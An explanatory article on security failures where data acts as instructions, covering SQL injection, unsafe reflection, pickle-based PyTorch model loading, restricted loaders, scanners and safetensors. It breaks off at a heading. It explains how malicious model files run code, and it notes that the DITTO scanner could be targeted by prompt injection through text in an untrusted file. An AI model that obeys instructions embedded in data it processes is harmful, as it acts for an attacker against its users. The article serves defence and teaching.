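# Data treated as instructions in machine-learning systems: model files, templates, datasets, notebooks and prompts

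## How data becomes instructions, and how to tell when a gap is closed

Data treated as instructions is a class of security failure in which content that a computer's owner meant it to store, display or analyse ends up controlling what the computer does. The failure is decades older than machine learning, but machine-learning work is unusually exposed to it because practitioners routinely download trained models, their settings, datasets and notebooks from strangers. The finished system may later read web pages and emails that strangers wrote. Whether an input is safe to accept depends less on what it looks like than on which programs will read it and what they can do with its content.

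### Bytes and the programs that act on them

A file is a sequence of bytes, numbers from 0 to 255, and nothing in the bytes alone makes them a picture, a letter or a program. They become instructions when a component reads them and acts on their content, so the same bytes can be inert in a text editor and run as a command elsewhere. Such a component is an interpreter, in a broader sense than programmers usually mean. Interpreters in this sense include language runtimes such as Python, file loaders, template engines (programs that fill in the blanks in a text), browsers and language models.

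Ordinary hardware does not firmly separate data from instructions. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, held its program in switches and cables, and setting up a new program could take three weeks. The stored-program design, which John von Neumann described in a 1945 report on work by J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, put programs into the same memory as the numbers they worked on. The vast majority of computers still work this way. Compilers and program loaders depend on this design because they have to handle instructions as data before those instructions can run.

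The problem appears when a program writes data in the wrong place. CERT.at's *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an essay from Austria's computer emergency response team, uses the buffer overflow as its example. Memory stores and returns bits regardless of how the processor later uses them. In a buffer overflow, a program copies in an input that is too long for the space it reserved, and the excess overwrites the stored address where the processor should continue. The processor then continues at whatever address the input put there.

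Hardware makers have since restored part of the separation between instructions and data. The PDP-11/45 minicomputer could already keep the two in distinct spaces, and modern processors let the operating system mark regions of memory as non-executable. This marking stops newly delivered code from running, but an input that contains no code can still do harm by directing the processor to code already in memory. In CERT.at's view, the best way to eliminate the problem is to use memory-safe languages, which don't leave the checking of buffer sizes to the programmer.

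### A restaurant's name in a database query

One level up, where the interpreter is itself a piece of software, databases offer the clearest case. Programs send their requests to many databases in a language called SQL. Here is a request for the address of a restaurant, adapted from CERT.at's essay:

```
SELECT street FROM restaurants WHERE name = 'Zur Post'
```

A website might build this line by taking whatever name a visitor typed and pasting it between the two quotation marks. That works for years. Then a visitor looks for Fred's Pizza:

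```
SELECT street FROM restaurants WHERE name = 'Fred's Pizza'
```

The database's parser, which works out the structure of a command, treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark. It reads the name as "Fred" and the rest of the line as more SQL. That text isn't valid SQL, so the visitor gets an error message. Nobody has attacked anything, but the fault is already there, because part of a restaurant's name has left the slot for values and become part of the command. In SQL injection, a visitor chooses the characters after the apostrophe so that they form valid SQL, and the database carries them out.

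Escaping marks the apostrophe so that the parser treats it as part of the name. It is the most obvious repair, but OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, strongly discourages relying on it. Its *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* describes escaping as frail and says it can't be guaranteed to stop every injection. One problem is that escaping rules differ between databases. For example, a backslash may escape a quotation mark in MySQL but not in PostgreSQL, according to course notes from Rutgers University.

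A parameterised query avoids the question of how to write the apostrophe. The developer writes the command with a placeholder where the name will go:

```
SELECT street FROM restaurants WHERE name = ?
```

The protection comes from parsing the command before the data arrives. SQLite's documentation page *Prepared Statement Object* compares the SQL text to source code and the prepared statement to the compiled program. The database compiles the command with a placeholder in it, the application binds a value to the placeholder, and then the command runs. PostgreSQL's *PREPARE* describes a similar division, in which the database parses and analyses the statement in the first step and receives the values in the second. Because parsing is over by the time "Fred's Pizza" arrives, the apostrophe has no open quotation mark to close. PostgreSQL may still choose a different plan for the search depending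 on the value, so the data can affect how the search is carried out, but it cannot turn the search into another command.

Placeholders can stand only for values. Table names, column names and the sort order are part of the command's structure, so a developer who lets visitors choose them must again assemble the command as text. OWASP advises taking these parts from the application's own code, or mapping the visitor's choice onto a list of expected names. GCVE, a public database of vulnerabilities, lists a critical SQL injection flaw, published in February 2026, in the clause that sets the sort order in the accounting program FacturaScripts.

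The protection also holds only for the query that uses it. Aalto University's *Parameterized Queries and SQL Injection*, a course chapter, teaches the technique with Python 3.14, where the letter t before a quotation mark creates a template whose values go to the database separately. An f in place of the t looks almost identical but pastes the values straight into the text. A value can be dangerous even if it comes from the application's own database. The notes from Rutgers University describe "second-order" injection, in which an application stores a visitor's text safely and later pastes it into a different query as trusted data.

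Whether a repair closes a gap is a separate question from whether developers have applied it. MySQL introduced prepared statements in 2004, as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and the FBI reminded manufacturers in *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), after a campaign that hit thousands of organisations. Even so, SQL injection ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the flaw as now rare in websites. Both may be right, since MITRE ranks weaknesses by the vulnerabilities people report in software of every kind, not by the share of live websites with the flaw.

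### What a machine-learning system takes in

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often billions, called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. Someone who publishes a model therefore publishes mostly numbers, along with a description of the calculation to perform on them. Multiplying these numbers doesn't run any code chosen by the publisher, but loading the file that contains them may.

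A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words that each have a number in the model's vocabulary. The model computes how likely each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. The surrounding program picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the step. The prompt is the text the model starts from. It commonly combines, in one sequence of tokens, the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents the question concerns. Prompt injection occurs when the model follows an instruction in text it was given only to process. People disagree about whether this failure resembles SQL injection.

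A model hub is a website where people publish models and datasets for anyone to download. Hugging Face runs the best-known one. A single line of Python can fetch a model from a hub and load it, so several interpreters may have read a stranger's files before the user has looked at any of them. An agent is a language model connected to tools. A program parses what the model writes and then acts on it, for example by sending an email or running a command. In a 2025 workshop paper, von Hippel and Miyazono treat the security of tool use as a problem of language-theoretic security, a field mainly concerned with how programs recognise and handle their inputs. On that view, the model's output is another input that a program has to interpret.

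A team that takes a public model and builds an agent on it meets material from strangers in roughly this order:

1. The model file, which holds the weights.
2. Configuration files from the same repository, and sometimes Python code that the loading library offers to run.
3. Templates, above all the chat template, a small program that turns a list of messages into the single text a language model reads.
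4. Datasets for further training or for testing, with whatever code or settings tell the library how to read them.
5. Notebooks, which are documents that mix explanations, code and the saved results of running that code.
6. Text that arrives while the system is in use, such as users' messages, web pages, emails and the results that tools return.

The order varies in practice, and a single download often delivers several of these at once.

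### Four steps for judging an input

OWASP's *A03:2021* (2021), an entry in the foundation's ranking of web security risks, remarks of injection that "the concept is identical among all interpreters." If so, one procedure should serve for a model file as well as for a search box. It has four steps:

1. Find every interpreter the input reaches.
2. Ask what the input can name or select in each of them.
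3. Ask with whose authority the result runs.
4. Classify the repair, and decide whether the gap is closed, narrowed or contained.

People most often cut the first step short because the interpreter that matters may be far from where the input enters. Log4j is a Java library that programs use to write log entries. Versions 2.0 to 2.14.1 looked for certain expressions in the text they logged and evaluated them, and one kind of expression could make the library fetch code from another machine and run it. A developer who logged a visitor's user name had good reason to think the name was just text being written to a file. The flaw became public in December 2021 under the name Log4Shell and received the highest possible severity score, according to the notes from Rutgers University. Interpreters also change over time, so a finding that some kind of file is harmless applies only to particular software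 in a particular version. Web pages, for example, were static documents until browsers began running JavaScript, as CERT.at points out.

The second step can be viewed as a scale. At the bottom, the input only supplies a value for a slot. Further up, it picks from a list that a developer wrote, or names any function or class the program can find. At the top, it contains a whole program. The middle of the scale is easy to underrate because an input there may be a single harmless-looking word.

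An interpreter normally runs with the full authority of the person who started it. On a researcher's laptop, that can include reading private files and using saved passwords for the hub and the company's servers. The stranger who wrote the input has none of these rights. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. David C recommends viewing language models as inherently confusable deputies.

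The fourth step sorts repairs into four kinds. All of them are in use outside machine learning.

| Kind of repair | Example | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the interpreter | Start a program directly with a list of arguments, with no command shell in between | Closed |
| Restrict its language | Accept only names on an approved list | Narrowed |
| Filter its inputs | Block requests that look like SQL injection | Narrowed |
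| Limit its powers | Give the website a database account that can only read | Contained |

Removing the interpreter means keeping the input from reaching it. A parameterised query does this even though the SQL parser is still there, because the parser reads only the developer's text and never the visitor's value. Similarly, CERT.at notes that Microsoft's .docx files are not allowed to contain macros, the small programs that can travel inside office documents. PDF doesn't have separate file types for documents with and without code, so a reader cannot tell from the name whether a PDF contains any.

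Filters try to recognise bad input before it reaches the interpreter, but they don't remove any of the interpreter's abilities. CISA and the FBI call such techniques brittle and hard to enforce at scale. A list of permitted forms works better than a list of forbidden ones, which misses any bad input its author did not foresee.

The verdict on a gap is "closed" when, barring a parser bug, nothing in the input can select code or actions. It is "narrowed" when fewer inputs can do so but some still can, and "contained" when inputs can still do so but external limits restrict the damage. A gap can be both narrowed and contained, and many sensible systems leave it that way without closing it.

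A gap counts as closed here if the input neither names something that an interpreter looks up and runs nor contains an expression that it evaluates. The input can still supply values for the developer's own calculation, such as the number of times a loop runs. Read literally, the definition of "closed" would rule this out and exclude almost every program, because programs branch on their data. A menu of options is a borderline case. It counts as narrowed, even if the developer wrote every option, because the input still selects one and somebody has to vouch for each.

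Parser bugs are an exception. Even a parser for the plainest format can contain a buffer overflow, which may let an attacker take over the machine with a file of numbers. Such a bug can be fixed without changing the format. But when a format lets its files name functions to call, the loader is working as designed when it calls them, so fixing bugs won't help.

The kind of repair suggests whether a gap is closed but doesn't settle it. Restricting a language to a list of approved functions narrows the gap, while restricting it to plain numbers closes it. A filter can also close a gap if it first converts the input to a number, because that leaves no text for the parser to misread. Limits on a system's powers vary the most in how well they work. For example, running code on a separate machine does very little to contain an attack if that machine still holds the company's passwords.

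### One configuration file in three designs

Suppose a program trains models and reads its settings from a small file that someone else wrote. In the first design the file may hold only numbers:

```
{"layers": 12, "learning_rate": 0.001}
```

The program accepts two settings from the file, the size of the model and the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights. The only interpreter that reads the file is a JSON parser, which handles numbers, text, true and false, null, and ways to group them. The program checks that both settings are numbers and uses them in its own calculations. The parser runs with the user's full authority, but the gap is closed because the file's author can't direct the parser or name anything for the program to run. The numbers can still cause problems. A setting of a billion layers would exhaust the computer's memory, but checking that the number is within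 a permitted range prevents this.

This conclusion depends on both the file and its loader. A developer could read the same line with Python's `eval` function, which evaluates any text as Python code, and get the same result. But the gap would then be open, because the next file could contain code instead of numbers. The notes from Rutgers University recommend parsers that accept only literals, meaning plain written-out values.

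The second design lets the file choose the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Many such procedures exist and users like to try new ones, so the developer lets the file give the name of a class, which is a piece of code that describes a kind of object:

```
{"layers": 12, "optimizer": "training_tools.Adam"}
```

The JSON parser is as harmless as before, but the loader then takes the name, finds the class and constructs an object from it, which runs code. The loader and the Python runtime are therefore interpreters too. The file contains only a name, but it can name any class on the user's machine, including ones unrelated to training, and the selected code runs with the user's permissions. Finding code by its name while a program runs is called reflection, and programmers call this use of it unsafe reflection. GCVE's *Use of Externally-Controlled Input to Select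 Classes or Code ('Unsafe Reflection')* recommends rewriting the program without reflection or preventing outside input from choosing classes. Either change closes the gap, because the name in the file no longer reaches an interpreter. The entry also recommends accepting only approved names, which narrows the gap. How much it narrows depends on the list and on whether the file may supply arguments for the classes it names. For example, if an approved class writes a log to any location the file specifies, an attacker can use it to overwrite the user's documents.

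In the third design, users want the results of each run in a folder with a suitable name, so the developer passes text settings through a template engine:

```
{"layers": 12, "output_folder": "results/{{ model_name }}"}
```

The engine replaces the part in double braces with the model's name. It does this by evaluating the text between the braces as an expression, which the file's author writes in the engine's own small language. Some engines give the expression access to only a few variables. Others let it call functions or inspect the objects passed to the engine, so the author is writing a program, which again runs with the user's permissions.

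All four kinds of repair can be applied to this design, with different results. If the only need is to insert a model's name, the developer can drop the engine and replace one fixed marker with one piece of text, which closes the gap. If users need real expressions, a restricted template language narrows the gap, and the more it leaves out, the narrower the gap becomes. A filter that rejects suspicious expressions also narrows the gap, but only to the extent that it interprets expressions the same way the engine does. Reading the file in an isolated process with no network connection and no passwords contains the damage without restricting what the author can write.

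Real loaders tend to move through all three designs in turn as developers add features in response to reasonable requests, and old files keep working. Once a loader accepts class names and template expressions, the gap is as wide as in the third design, even if the file a user opens contains only two numbers. That file is harmless, but the author of the next one can use any feature the loader supports.

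## Loading a model file saved with pickle

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. PyTorch, the main library for developing models, uses it by default. Like the second configuration file above, a pickle file can name classes for the loader to instantiate. It can also name ordinary functions, supply their arguments and pass the result of one call to the next. Anyone who loads such a file without restrictions runs a small program that the file's author wrote.

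### How the pickle machine rebuilds an object

Deserialization means rebuilding a saved object in memory. A loader only has to copy a number, but an object of a developer-defined class is harder to rebuild because a format with a fixed set of types has no entry for that class. Pickle solves this by storing a sequence of operations that produce the object when run in order. The part of Python that runs them is called the pickle machine.

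The machine works mainly on a stack, a pile of values where operations add and remove items only at the top. About half of the operations only put new data on the stack, according to *PICKLEFUZZER* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026). A separate numbered store, the memo, keeps values for reuse. The machine has no loops, branches or arithmetic. When it reaches the `STOP` operation, it returns the value on top of the stack as the loaded object.

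Two operations matter most for security. `GLOBAL` imports a named module (a file of Python code) and puts a named function or class from it on the stack. `REDUCE` takes a function or class and its arguments off the stack, calls it with those arguments and puts the result on the stack.

PyTorch often keeps a model's weights in an ordered dictionary, which maps names to values and preserves their order. The table below shows what happens when Python loads one with a single entry, `layers`, set to 12. The table leaves out the header and the memo.

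| Operation in the file | What the pickle machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL collections OrderedDict` | Imports `collections` and fetches the class `OrderedDict` | The class |
| `EMPTY_TUPLE` | Adds an empty set of arguments | The class, `()` |
| `REDUCE` | Calls the class with no arguments | An empty dictionary |
| `BINUNICODE 'layers'` | Adds a piece of text | The dictionary, `'layers'` |
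| `BININT1 12` | Adds a number | The dictionary, `'layers'`, `12` |
| `SETITEM` | Stores 12 under the name `layers` | The dictionary with its entry |
| `STOP` | Returns the dictionary | Empty |

The first row is where the file specifies what to import. The pickle machine reads two pieces of text from the file, and it would import any other function on the user's machine in the same way as the ordered dictionary. The arguments also come from the file, so if the file's author names a function that deletes documents, they can specify which ones. All of this happens before `STOP`, so inspecting the loaded object afterwards is too late to prevent it.

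The names get into the file when somebody saves the object. A class can define a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments to call it with. Python runs this method during saving and writes the result into the file. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a class for tensors, the arrays of numbers that models consist of. Its `__reduce__` returns a function that reads weights from disk, along with the name of the file to read. During loading, the pickle machine calls that function with that file name, without calling `__reduce__` again or checking the call against the class's own code. Someone can also write the operations by hand, without saving an object.

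The security company Trail of Bits' 2021 article *Never a dill moment* describes two features that make the pickle machine look safer than it is. The machine keeps its operations separate from the memory it writes to, much as the PDP-11/45 could, so a pickle can't rewrite itself while it runs, but the file can contain harmful operations from the start. The machine also has no loops or branches, but the functions a pickle calls are ordinary Python and can contain both. Even without `REDUCE`, `GLOBAL` carries some risk because importing a module runs its code.

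*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds operations that alter an existing object, such as `SETITEM`, to those that need watching. In the table above, `SETITEM` fills in a dictionary that the file has just created, but a file can also import an object that the rest of the program is using and change it.

PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains that `torch.save` has written a ZIP archive by default since version 1.6.0. The archive usually stores the weights as raw numbers in separate files, and a pickle named `data.pkl` describes the objects they belong to. The numbers are inert, but `torch.load` must process `data.pkl` to rebuild those objects.

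### Plain loading

The simplest loaders carry out every operation in the file with the user's full permissions. Python's `pickle.load` works this way, and so does `torch.load` if the caller sets `weights_only` to `False`. The user's only protection is the honesty of whoever wrote the file. Python's documentation has long warned, "Only unpickle data you trust." It also suggests signing files, which lets a recipient detect tampering but doesn't limit what the signed file can do.

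In January 2021, Trail of Bits contacted PyTorch's maintainers about the practice of sharing pickled models. The maintainers said they would consider adding more warnings, but that users were responsible for making sure a model came from someone trustworthy. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as distributed with version 2.6, states that "Pytorch models are programs", advises users to run untrusted ones in isolation and says they must never load an untrusted file with `weights_only=False`.

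Kellas and colleagues list malicious pickle models that researchers found on Hugging Face, some of which stole passwords or opened a connection that let an attacker control the machine. Attacks can also come from inside an organization. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, a 2024 post to developers, mentions an intern at ByteDance who attacked the training of models on a large cluster, partly by inserting code into checkpoints, the files that save a model's state during training. Anyone allowed to overwrite a checkpoint can run code with the permissions of whoever loads it next, yet teams tend to trust their own checkpoints.

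Plain loading is reasonable if the user saved the file and nobody else can write to the storage it is on. For other files, loading in an isolated process contains the damage, as it did for the configuration file. The process has to stay isolated for as long as it uses the model, because the loaded object can also contain code that runs later.

### PyTorch's approved list

With `weights_only=True`, `torch.load` uses PyTorch's own restricted pickle machine, introduced in version 1.13. It reads the same files but handles `GLOBAL` differently. In an earlier release of the source code, the loader looks up each name from the file in a table that pairs approved names with the functions or classes they stand for. If the name isn't there, loading stops with an error, and the loader never imports anything named in the file.

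The ordered dictionary from the example passes. `GLOBAL` joins the two pieces of text into `collections.OrderedDict`, finds that name on the list and puts the class on the stack. `REDUCE` also checks that the class is on the list before calling it. The other entries are mostly tensors, their number formats and the functions that reassemble them. Users can approve more names, but that release blocked a few modules, such as Python's interface to the operating system, even if a user had approved names from them.

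PyTorch made this loader the default in version 2.6, after warning users since version 2.4. The developers said they made the change because plain pickle can import and run arbitrary functions. In the announcement of 29 January 2025, PyTorch (2025) called the new default an important security improvement, though in the post to developers it had promised only to improve safety "incrementally". The change broke existing programs. A model saved whole, as a Python object with its own class, now fails to load unless the user approves its classes or turns the restriction off. A table of plain tensors, the form PyTorch had long recommended, still loads.

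The approved list reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because a file can still choose which approved functions to call, in what order and with what arguments. PyTorch's current documentation acknowledges this and also warns that the loader doesn't protect against files designed to exhaust the computer's resources. A file can also produce a tensor of positions that lie outside the array they refer to, and a program that uses them after loading without checking may read or overwrite the wrong memory.

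### Two failures of the restricted loader

The restricted loader has had two serious flaws, both listed in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. With the first, CVE-2025-32434, a file could run any code its author chose, even with `weights_only=True`, in PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, rates it critical and credits Ji'an Zhou with finding it.

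The cause was an old file format. PyTorch once saved models as tar archives, and `torch.load` could still read them. Alexander Lent, commenting on Hanwate's (2025) bug report, *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch*, explains that such files "can only be loaded unsafely", and that the loader loaded them even when the user had asked for safety. Fedora, a version of Linux, prepared a patch for its own copy of PyTorch that makes the loader refuse tar archives when the restriction is on, but leaves the approved list unchanged.

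The flaw was in the implementation. The design allowed only calls on the list, but one route through the code didn't enforce this. Anyone who checked only the restricted pickle machine would have missed the flaw, because the user's file could reach another interpreter. The repair fixed the problem by removing that interpreter from restricted loading.

Version 2.6.0, which fixed the flaw, came out eleven weeks before the flaw became public, so people who upgraded promptly were safe by then. The people at risk had stayed on an older version and followed the advice to set `weights_only=True`. A developer who couldn't upgrade asked for help in the forum thread *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2* and was told that the flaw matters only to people who load untrusted models, which they shouldn't do in general. That is sensible advice, but it leaves little use for a restricted loader,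 which is meant to make files from less trusted sources safer to load.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, was in the restricted pickle machine itself. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), which also credits Zhou, reports that inadequate checks let the loader apply an operation meant for dictionaries to other kinds of object, and accept an array whose stated size didn't match the data in the archive. Either mistake could corrupt memory, which may let an attacker take control. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed both.

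This too was an implementation failure, of the kind that the definition of "closed" excludes as a parser bug. No unapproved name got past the list. But the design also contributed, because the restricted loader has to carry out more than thirty kinds of operation correctly on whatever objects a file has assembled, which leaves a lot of room for mistakes. PyTorch's security policy describes the loader as "secure to our knowledge" but says it has a much larger attack surface than safetensors, a format for weights that contains no operations.

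Fixes also take time to reach users. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747*, a page in the Linux distribution's security tracker, lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable and classes the flaw as minor. One of these packages is version 2.6.0, which has the fix for the tar archives but not the later fix. The PyTorch version therefore matters as much as the setting for anyone who relies on `weights_only=True`.

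### What an approved list shuts out

An approved list protects people only if they leave it on, and they will turn it off if it rejects files they need. Kellas and colleagues measured how often PyTorch's default list would reject a model. They could analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickle files. In 219 of those analysed, or 15.4%, at least one model needed a function or class that wasn't on the list. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month.

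All the rejections came from just 36 missing names, most of them mundane. Many belonged to well-known libraries such as NumPy, which handles arrays of numbers. But a user who just wants a model to work can't easily tell whether a particular function is safe to approve.

Some library developers make the decision for their users. flair, a text-analysis library, saves models that need functions outside the list, so its developers made its loading function turn the restriction off. Someone who loads a flair model in the documented way gets unrestricted loading without asking for it. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals*, a documentation page for its Megatron library, describes a better approach. Megatron adds its own classes to PyTorch's list and reads one kind of saved data with an even stricter loader, which accepts only the few types that data can contain.

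Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to produce suitable lists automatically. Given a library's source code and the class of model the user expects to load, it determines which types of object that class can contain, directly or through other objects, and which functions their `__reduce__` methods return. It then produces a list of names that a file may import and a much shorter list of those it may call. The analysis took a median of 14 seconds and has to run again only when the library changes.

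The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and on 84 models they classed as malicious. It loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8%) and rejected all 84 malicious ones. PyTorch's restricted loader also rejected all 84 but loaded only 157 of the benign models.

PyTorch's loader accepted every model from twelve of the libraries and none from the other four, which were flair, PyAnnote and two versions of the image-recognition software YOLO. PickleBall's gains over PyTorch's loader all came from those four. It loaded 17 of 18 flair models and 10 of 14 from PyAnnote, but only 19 of 63 from the two versions of YOLO. It also failed to load two models that PyTorch's loader had accepted, because those models read another pickle file while in use.

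Blocking all 84 malicious files doesn't show that PickleBall would stop an attacker who targeted it, because none of the files was written to get past it. Researchers had collected 82 of them from earlier finds, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two to test scanners. (Qin and colleagues later judged one of the 84 to be benign.) PickleBall's lists of permitted names are also broad. The list for flair allowed 1,186 names, although the flair models contained only 34, and it still left out some of those 34. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions to do harm, which they compare to attacks that misuse code already in a computer's memory. They knew of no such attack on PickleBall.

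All these lists reduce the risk, but how much depends on who wrote them. Developers who write their own restricted loaders often get them wrong. Applegate and Kellas cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which 25% of the projects examined had insecure restricted loaders.

### Scanning before loading

A scanner reads the file before anyone loads it and reports what looks dangerous. It doesn't stop the load, so it works with any loader, and the user decides how to respond. Many scanners use a denylist of functions known to be dangerous. Others use an allowlist and report everything that isn't on it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded pickle files, combines the two.

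The basic weakness of lists of names is that the same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. Python's `getattr`, for example, fetches a part of an object by name. Qin and colleagues found that many YOLO models call it when they are loaded. An attacker can also use it to reach something that the file doesn't name directly. A scanner that reports every use of `getattr` raises a false alarm for each of those models, but one that ignores it may miss an attack.

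In October 2026, Qin and colleagues published a comparison of their own scanner, DITTO, with three others. Their test set contained 959 benign and 92 malicious files, including most of the PickleBall collection. Each scanner's error rates cover only the files it could read.

| Scanner | Method | Files it could read | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
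| PickleScan | Both lists | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | Use in context | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

Fickling's default allowlist is so short that it flags almost every real model, so its warnings do little to distinguish malicious models from safe ones. ModelScan raises few false alarms, but it couldn't read a fifth of the files. In the earlier test by Kellas and colleagues, ModelScan missed 9 of the 84 malicious models.

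PickleScan's false alarms matter most in practice because the hub relies on it. In a smaller set of 706 benign models, all from repositories created in the year to June 2026, it flagged 177, or 25.1%. If a company checked 1,000 downloaded models and exactly one was malicious, PickleScan would flag about 250 of the 999 harmless ones at that rate, while DITTO would flag seven at its own rate. Even if PickleScan also caught the malicious model, only about one in 250 of its alarms would be real. Somebody would have to examine each flagged model by hand, and is likely to stop looking after a few dozen false alarms.

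Qin and colleagues did not draw these 706 models at random from the hub. They used 685 files for which the hub had no valid scan result, plus 21 that it had labelled unsafe. PickleScan was bound to do badly on the 21, but leaving them out lowers its rate only to 22.8%. It is less clear how the other 685 differ from ordinary uploads. The hub's labels for 8,859 files from the same survey suggest that the difference depends heavily on what counts as an alarm. The hub marked only 21 of those files "unsafe", but gave 2,998, about a third, the milder label "caution".

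DITTO gets its better results by checking how a file uses a function as well as the function's name. It traces the file's operations without running the risky ones, picks out the steps that involve anything outside PyTorch's approved list, and asks a language model whether those steps look like a normal part of rebuilding the model. Its accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. The method also adds another interpreter that an attacker could target, because text from the untrusted file reaches the language model and could include instructions to it. Qin and colleagues tried such an attack in a preliminary test and DITTO still caught it, but they don't rule out that a more sophisticated attempt would succeed.

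Researchers and publishers of malicious models have both got files past scanners, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a file is safe. Warnings are also weak evidence that a file is unsafe. Scanning reduces the risk somewhat, and it is most useful alongside a restricted loader, which refuses unapproved functions even if the scanner misses them.

### Signs of trouble

The restricted loader's error message is the warning most users will see. In the forum thread *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*, a user posted the message they got when a model file named a NumPy function. It says the file "can still be loaded" and gives two options. The first is to run the command again with `weights_only=False`, which "will likely succeed" but can let the file run arbitrary code, so the user must trust the file's source. The second is to approve the function by name, if the user trusts it. The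 quickest fix is listed first, so a user in a hurry may remove the protection just after it has flagged something in the file.

The error means that the file refers to something that a plain table of weights doesn't need, but the file isn't necessarily malicious, as the 219 repositories show. PyTorch's `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint` function lists the unapproved names in a file without running it, although it can miss types that the file builds during loading. If the names are familiar and belong to the library that made the model, the user can approve them for that one load. If any of them relates to running commands, opening network connections or evaluating text as code, it doesn't belong in a file of weights. If the user can't tell, it is better to ask the publisher for the weights in another format than to turn off the check.

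A loader that falls back to plain pickle is worse, because it gives no error. In March 2026 a researcher using the name ez-lbz reported this behaviour in `torch.export.load`, which reads PyTorch's newer .pt2 format (*pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize*, 2026). If the restricted attempt fails, the function can try again without the restriction, which gives full access to the very files that failed the check. It can also skip the restriction if a setting inside the file specifies pickle. In both cases the file's author can influence whether the check applies. Unlike the two flaws in the restricted loader, this one is in the design, since the fallback works as its developers intended. OSV's *PyTorch pt2 Loading deserialization* lists it as CVE-2026-4538 with a low severity, because an attack has to start from the user's own machine. According to the entry, the project had not yet responded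 to the report.

Some libraries, such as flair, turn the restriction off. Users can override this by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1, which makes every call to `torch.load` use the restricted loader. Some models will then fail to load, but the failure is visible. The variable has no effect on code that calls Python's pickle directly. To find such code, a developer can define a new class, save a harmless object of that class in a model file, and load the file with the library. No approved list can include the new class, so if the file loads without an error, the library has read it with plain pickle.

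## Storing weights in a format that holds only numbers

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in September 2022, stores a short description of some arrays, followed by their raw numbers. The file cannot name functions, so its loader does not have to screen them as a restricted loader does.

### An 88-byte model file

Take a model with a single 2×2 array of 32-bit numbers, called `layer1.w`, with 1 and 2 in the first row and 3 and 4 in the second. Under the rules in Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the library's documentation, the whole file can look like this:

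| Bytes | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | `40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | The header is 64 bytes long |
| 8–71 | `{"layer1.w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}` | The header, in JSON |
| 72–75 | `00 00 80 3F` | 1 |
| 76–79 | `00 00 00 40` | 2 |
| 80–83 | `00 00 40 40` | 3 |
| 84–87 | `00 00 80 40` | 4 |

The table gives the length and the data in hexadecimal, where 40 stands for 64, with the least significant byte first. The parser reads the first eight bytes to find where the header ends. The header gives the array's type, shape and two offsets, counted in bytes from the start of the data. Four numbers of four bytes each take up 16 bytes, which matches the offsets 0 and 16, so the parser can return those bytes as a 2×2 array.

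None of these fields can name a function for the parser to call. The shape and the offsets are whole numbers. The array's name is only a label, so giving an array the name of a function doesn't run that function. The type selects one of the number formats the parser knows, which determines only how wide each number is and how to read its bits. The header may also contain an entry called `__metadata__` for notes, in which both the labels and the values must be text. The parser doesn't look up any of this text as code or evaluate it.

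Unlike a pickle file, a file that holds only numbers can't rebuild an object of a developer-defined class. It also doesn't describe the model's calculation, so a program that loads the weights needs the model's code from somewhere else, usually an installed library.

### Checks the parser still has to make

A file that can't run code can still contain false sizes and offsets. The first eight bytes could give a header length of many gigabytes, so Hugging Face's parser rejects headers over 100 MB. The offsets could point past the end of the data. The dimensions could be so large that their product overflows the computer's integers and wraps round to a small number, which might match the offsets by accident.

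A subtler problem is that overlapping arrays can take up far more memory than the file. If a file contains 1 GB of data and its header lists 1,000 arrays that each cover all of it, a program that copies every array needs 1,000 GB of memory. The specification forbids overlaps, so the loaded arrays should never take up more memory than the file. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) lists overlapping offsets among the format's remaining weaknesses, but that applies only to parsers that don't check for overlaps.

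The specification also forbids unused bytes in the data, where someone could hide a second file. All these rules take little code to implement. Hugging Face says its library has about 400 lines, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, an older format for arrays.

### What the 2023 audit found

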